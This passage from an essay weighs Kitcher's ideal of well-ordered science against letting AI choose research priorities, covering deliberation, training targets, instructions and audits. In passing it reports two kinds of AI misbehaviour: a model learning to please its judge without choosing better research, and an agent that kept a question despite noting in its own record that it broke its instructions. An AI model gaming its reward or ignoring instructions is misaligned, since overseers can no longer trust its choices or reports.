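Kitcher objects to false promises mostly because of their consequences. They create pressure for quick results, as they did with the genome project, and they are an unreliable way to arrive at a good research agenda. An AI could avoid these problems by publishing honest reasons with its choices. If it published only a list, politicians and companies would supply their own reasons, probably including promises of cures. With the added restriction that public reasons must be honest, Kitcher's definition still doesn't require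 public discussion.

### Heidari and Mohseni's objection

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, think a real discussion of research priorities is essential. They assume for the sake of argument that AI outperforms people at the core tasks of science, and grant that it could know people's values perfectly. But in their view, a community works out what it values by deliberating, rather than by discovering fixed facts, and an AI that chose the questions would bypass this process. They compare this to an election, where even a perfect AI prediction of the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

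The comparison is convincing about authority, and it is consistent with Keren's view that a hypothetical decision binds nobody. It also points to a practical problem. An accurate election forecast depends on a campaign in which voters learn and argue about the candidates. If forecasts replaced elections for decades, people would have less reason to do either, and the forecasts would increasingly reflect unexamined opinions. The same could happen to opinions about research.

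The comparison is weaker as an objection to Kitcher, because a forecast predicts what real voters will do, whereas his standard is what better-informed and more considerate people would decide, so there is no real vote for the AI to replace. Heidari and Mohseni cite his 2001 book for the view that people settle what is significant by deliberating, but the deliberation in that book is imaginary. Their case has a stronger basis in what they call collective self-determination, an idea closer to Dewey than to Kitcher, which holds that a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue.

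Insisting on a real decision also has a drawback. Suppose an AI would put malaria first, and an assembly in a rich country would put it last. The election comparison explains why the assembly may decide, but it does not help malaria patients abroad, who have no vote in it. Heidari and Mohseni accept that human judgement can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. In an emergency, they would let a society use AI to get results before anyone understood them, if its citizens or their representatives democratically agreed. Even then, they would have people choose the aims.

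### Whether the public chooses now

Defenders of letting AI set the research agenda can reply that the public has little say in it today. Heidari and Mohseni concede that scientists and funders select most questions with little input from the people affected, but they see this as a reason to make deliberation more inclusive rather than replace it.

Critics who object that an AI bypasses the public are right about the long-term aim, but a government planning next year's grants has to compare the options it has. If the alternative is a closed panel of molecular biologists, the objection applies equally to the panel, because neither option involves public deliberation. The AI might at least consider people whom the panel overlooks.

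Panels still have two advantages over AI systems. A ministry can question panel members and replace them, whereas Heidari and Mohseni point out that AI systems cannot at present face professional sanctions or lose a reputation. A country also has many panels, which are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, warn that research methods become less varied when many groups consult the same models. So the reply is a good argument for letting AI advise on research priorities, but not for letting it decide them.

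Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that combines people's preferences and proposes agendas, and they would delegate many routine choices to it. For major priorities, they want people to set the standards for judging an AI's proposals, adopt proposals only for reasons they can state, and keep real power to reject them. The public and its institutions would decide on goals, researchers would decide on hypotheses and methods, and a named researcher would be accountable for each question.

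That last rule would be hard to follow on a large scale. Fujimura's agents spent roughly half a day on each study. If 10,000 agents worked at that pace, they would produce 20,000 questions a day, and considering each one for half an hour would take 1,250 people working eight-hour days. Most of these reviewers would probably approve whatever they were shown. People would have more control if they concentrated on choosing the areas and standards, and examined only a sample of the questions.

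### The ideal as a training target

Developers could try to build Kitcher's ideal into an AI by rewarding it for choosing what ideal deliberators would choose. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) have already used a similar method with citations as the target. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, they trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair would receive more citations. Their best version was right 82.7% of the time. They then used a smaller version to train a second model to propose research. The second model wrote several ideas at a time, and each idea earned a reward based on how many of the others it beat.

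Citations measure scientists' attention, so a model trained on them automates something close to what Kitcher calls internal elitism. Both papers in each training pair also came from the same field and period, so the model could learn which of two malaria papers other researchers would cite more, but not whether research on malaria is more important than research on dark matter.

To aim at Kitcher's ideal, developers would need to know which projects ideal deliberators would prefer. Nobody knows this, so developers would have to use the judgements of real citizens who had learned about the projects and discussed them. If a panel could compare 50 pairs of projects in a weekend, collecting as many comparisons as Tong and colleagues used would take more than 14,000 panels. A capable model might learn from far fewer comparisons, but there would still be many kinds of project that no panel had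 considered.

Discussion seems to produce more consistent judgements. When Baig and colleagues first asked researchers to rate proposals, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and the team kept only the ratings given with strong confidence. It reached 77% once the team also dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores. This filtering makes a test more reliable, but it removes the close calls. A model trained on such data would learn that malaria matters more than baldness, but little about how to rank malaria against dementia.

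The AI could also learn to score well with its judge without choosing better research. Three other AI models rated the ideas of Tong and colleagues' larger trained model above those of its untrained version in 81.5% of cases, but nobody carried out the ideas. If citizens' judgements were the reward, an AI might learn to write proposals that sound considerate towards the worst off. Its training would also preserve the priorities citizens held in the year the panels met. If a new pandemic changed what citizens wanted, the AI would keep following the old priorities until somebody convened new panels and retrained it.

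### Citizens' priorities in the instructions

It would be easier to have real citizens, such as a mini-public, choose the research area and then write their choice into the AI's instructions. Fujimura says that leaving the question to an AI makes the human choice of area "small, explicit and testable". A funder could change the area every year without retraining the AI.

At present, people choose the research questions that AI systems work on. The US Department of Energy selected the 26 challenges that direct the Genesis Mission's AI research, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). *Agon* (2026) describes a research system whose users choose the questions. Letting users choose gives more people a say, but each user chooses alone and need not consider anyone else's needs.

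A panel would have to learn what the possible research could achieve and then agree on weights, as in Kitcher's procedure. It would also need to know how the agents respond to different wordings, which members could not guess. The phrase "societal problems", for example, led to two studies of wetlands, though it seems broad enough to include malaria and dementia. Organisers could run the agents with several versions of the instructions and show the panel the resulting questions. Topic selection takes about an hour, so the panel could see the results and revise its wording within a weekend.

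This approach can fail because the research area is only a small part of the instructions. Fujimura's main document has about 7,300 words, and another 2,400 words cover how the agent should find and score questions. Whoever writes these instructions decides how to weigh impact against novelty and whether to drop a question for lack of public data. In Fujimura's final runs, health accounted for 9% of the candidates but none of the chosen studies, so a quota for each field would help only if it applied to the studies the agents carried out.

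Agents may also ignore an instruction. In one run, an agent was asked for questions that depended on a newer capability. It kept its question even though it noted in its own record that the question could have been studied before 2024.

The other danger is that a company or ministry consults the public for show. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recommends that AI research work towards Kitcher's ideal, but it also reports critics' fear that powerful organisations collect free labour through collective exercises such as red-teaming, in which people search AI systems for flaws, and falsely market these exercises as democratic. A panel on research priorities would deserve the same suspicion if the company that owned the AI could ignore the panel's decision.

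### Auditing what the systems chose

Auditors could also use Kitcher's ideal to check an AI's choices afterwards. They would compare the questions the AI pursued with evidence of what informed and considerate people would want, such as disease-burden figures or the weights set by several panels. They would be looking for gross neglect, so they would not need a complete ideal agenda.

They would need full records, including the questions the AI rejected and why. Fujimura's agents kept such records, and the bird calls are known only because of them. A company that runs agents on its own computers has no general duty to keep such records or show them to outsiders. Public funders often lack the information too. Jimenez and colleagues note that few track the diversity of methods in the research they support.

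Auditors would also need to examine enough candidate questions. Suppose ideal deliberators would devote 5% of candidate questions to a certain disease. A fair system that wrote 15 independent candidates would leave the disease out 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46), so its omission from a single run would be weak evidence of bias. With 77 candidates, the chance would fall to about 2%, and the omission would be suspicious. Real candidates resemble one another, so auditors would need more than 77 for the same confidence.

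An audit can miss a problem that affects both the AI and the standard it is checked against. If doctors rarely record endometriosis, it will be missing from the agents' data and undercounted in the disease-burden figures, so the two will appear to match. Using a second AI as the auditor could make this worse. Jeannot warns that when systems built on the same models check one another, they share blind spots and their errors accumulate. Patients' groups and researchers from outside the field would be more likely to notice what was missing.

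When auditors need to review the choice of question depends on how much the study costs. If they object to a study that took half a day on a laptop, the funder has lost very little and can change the instructions for the next run. Auditors would have to see the list of rejected questions before anyone paid for a clinical trial or a new telescope.
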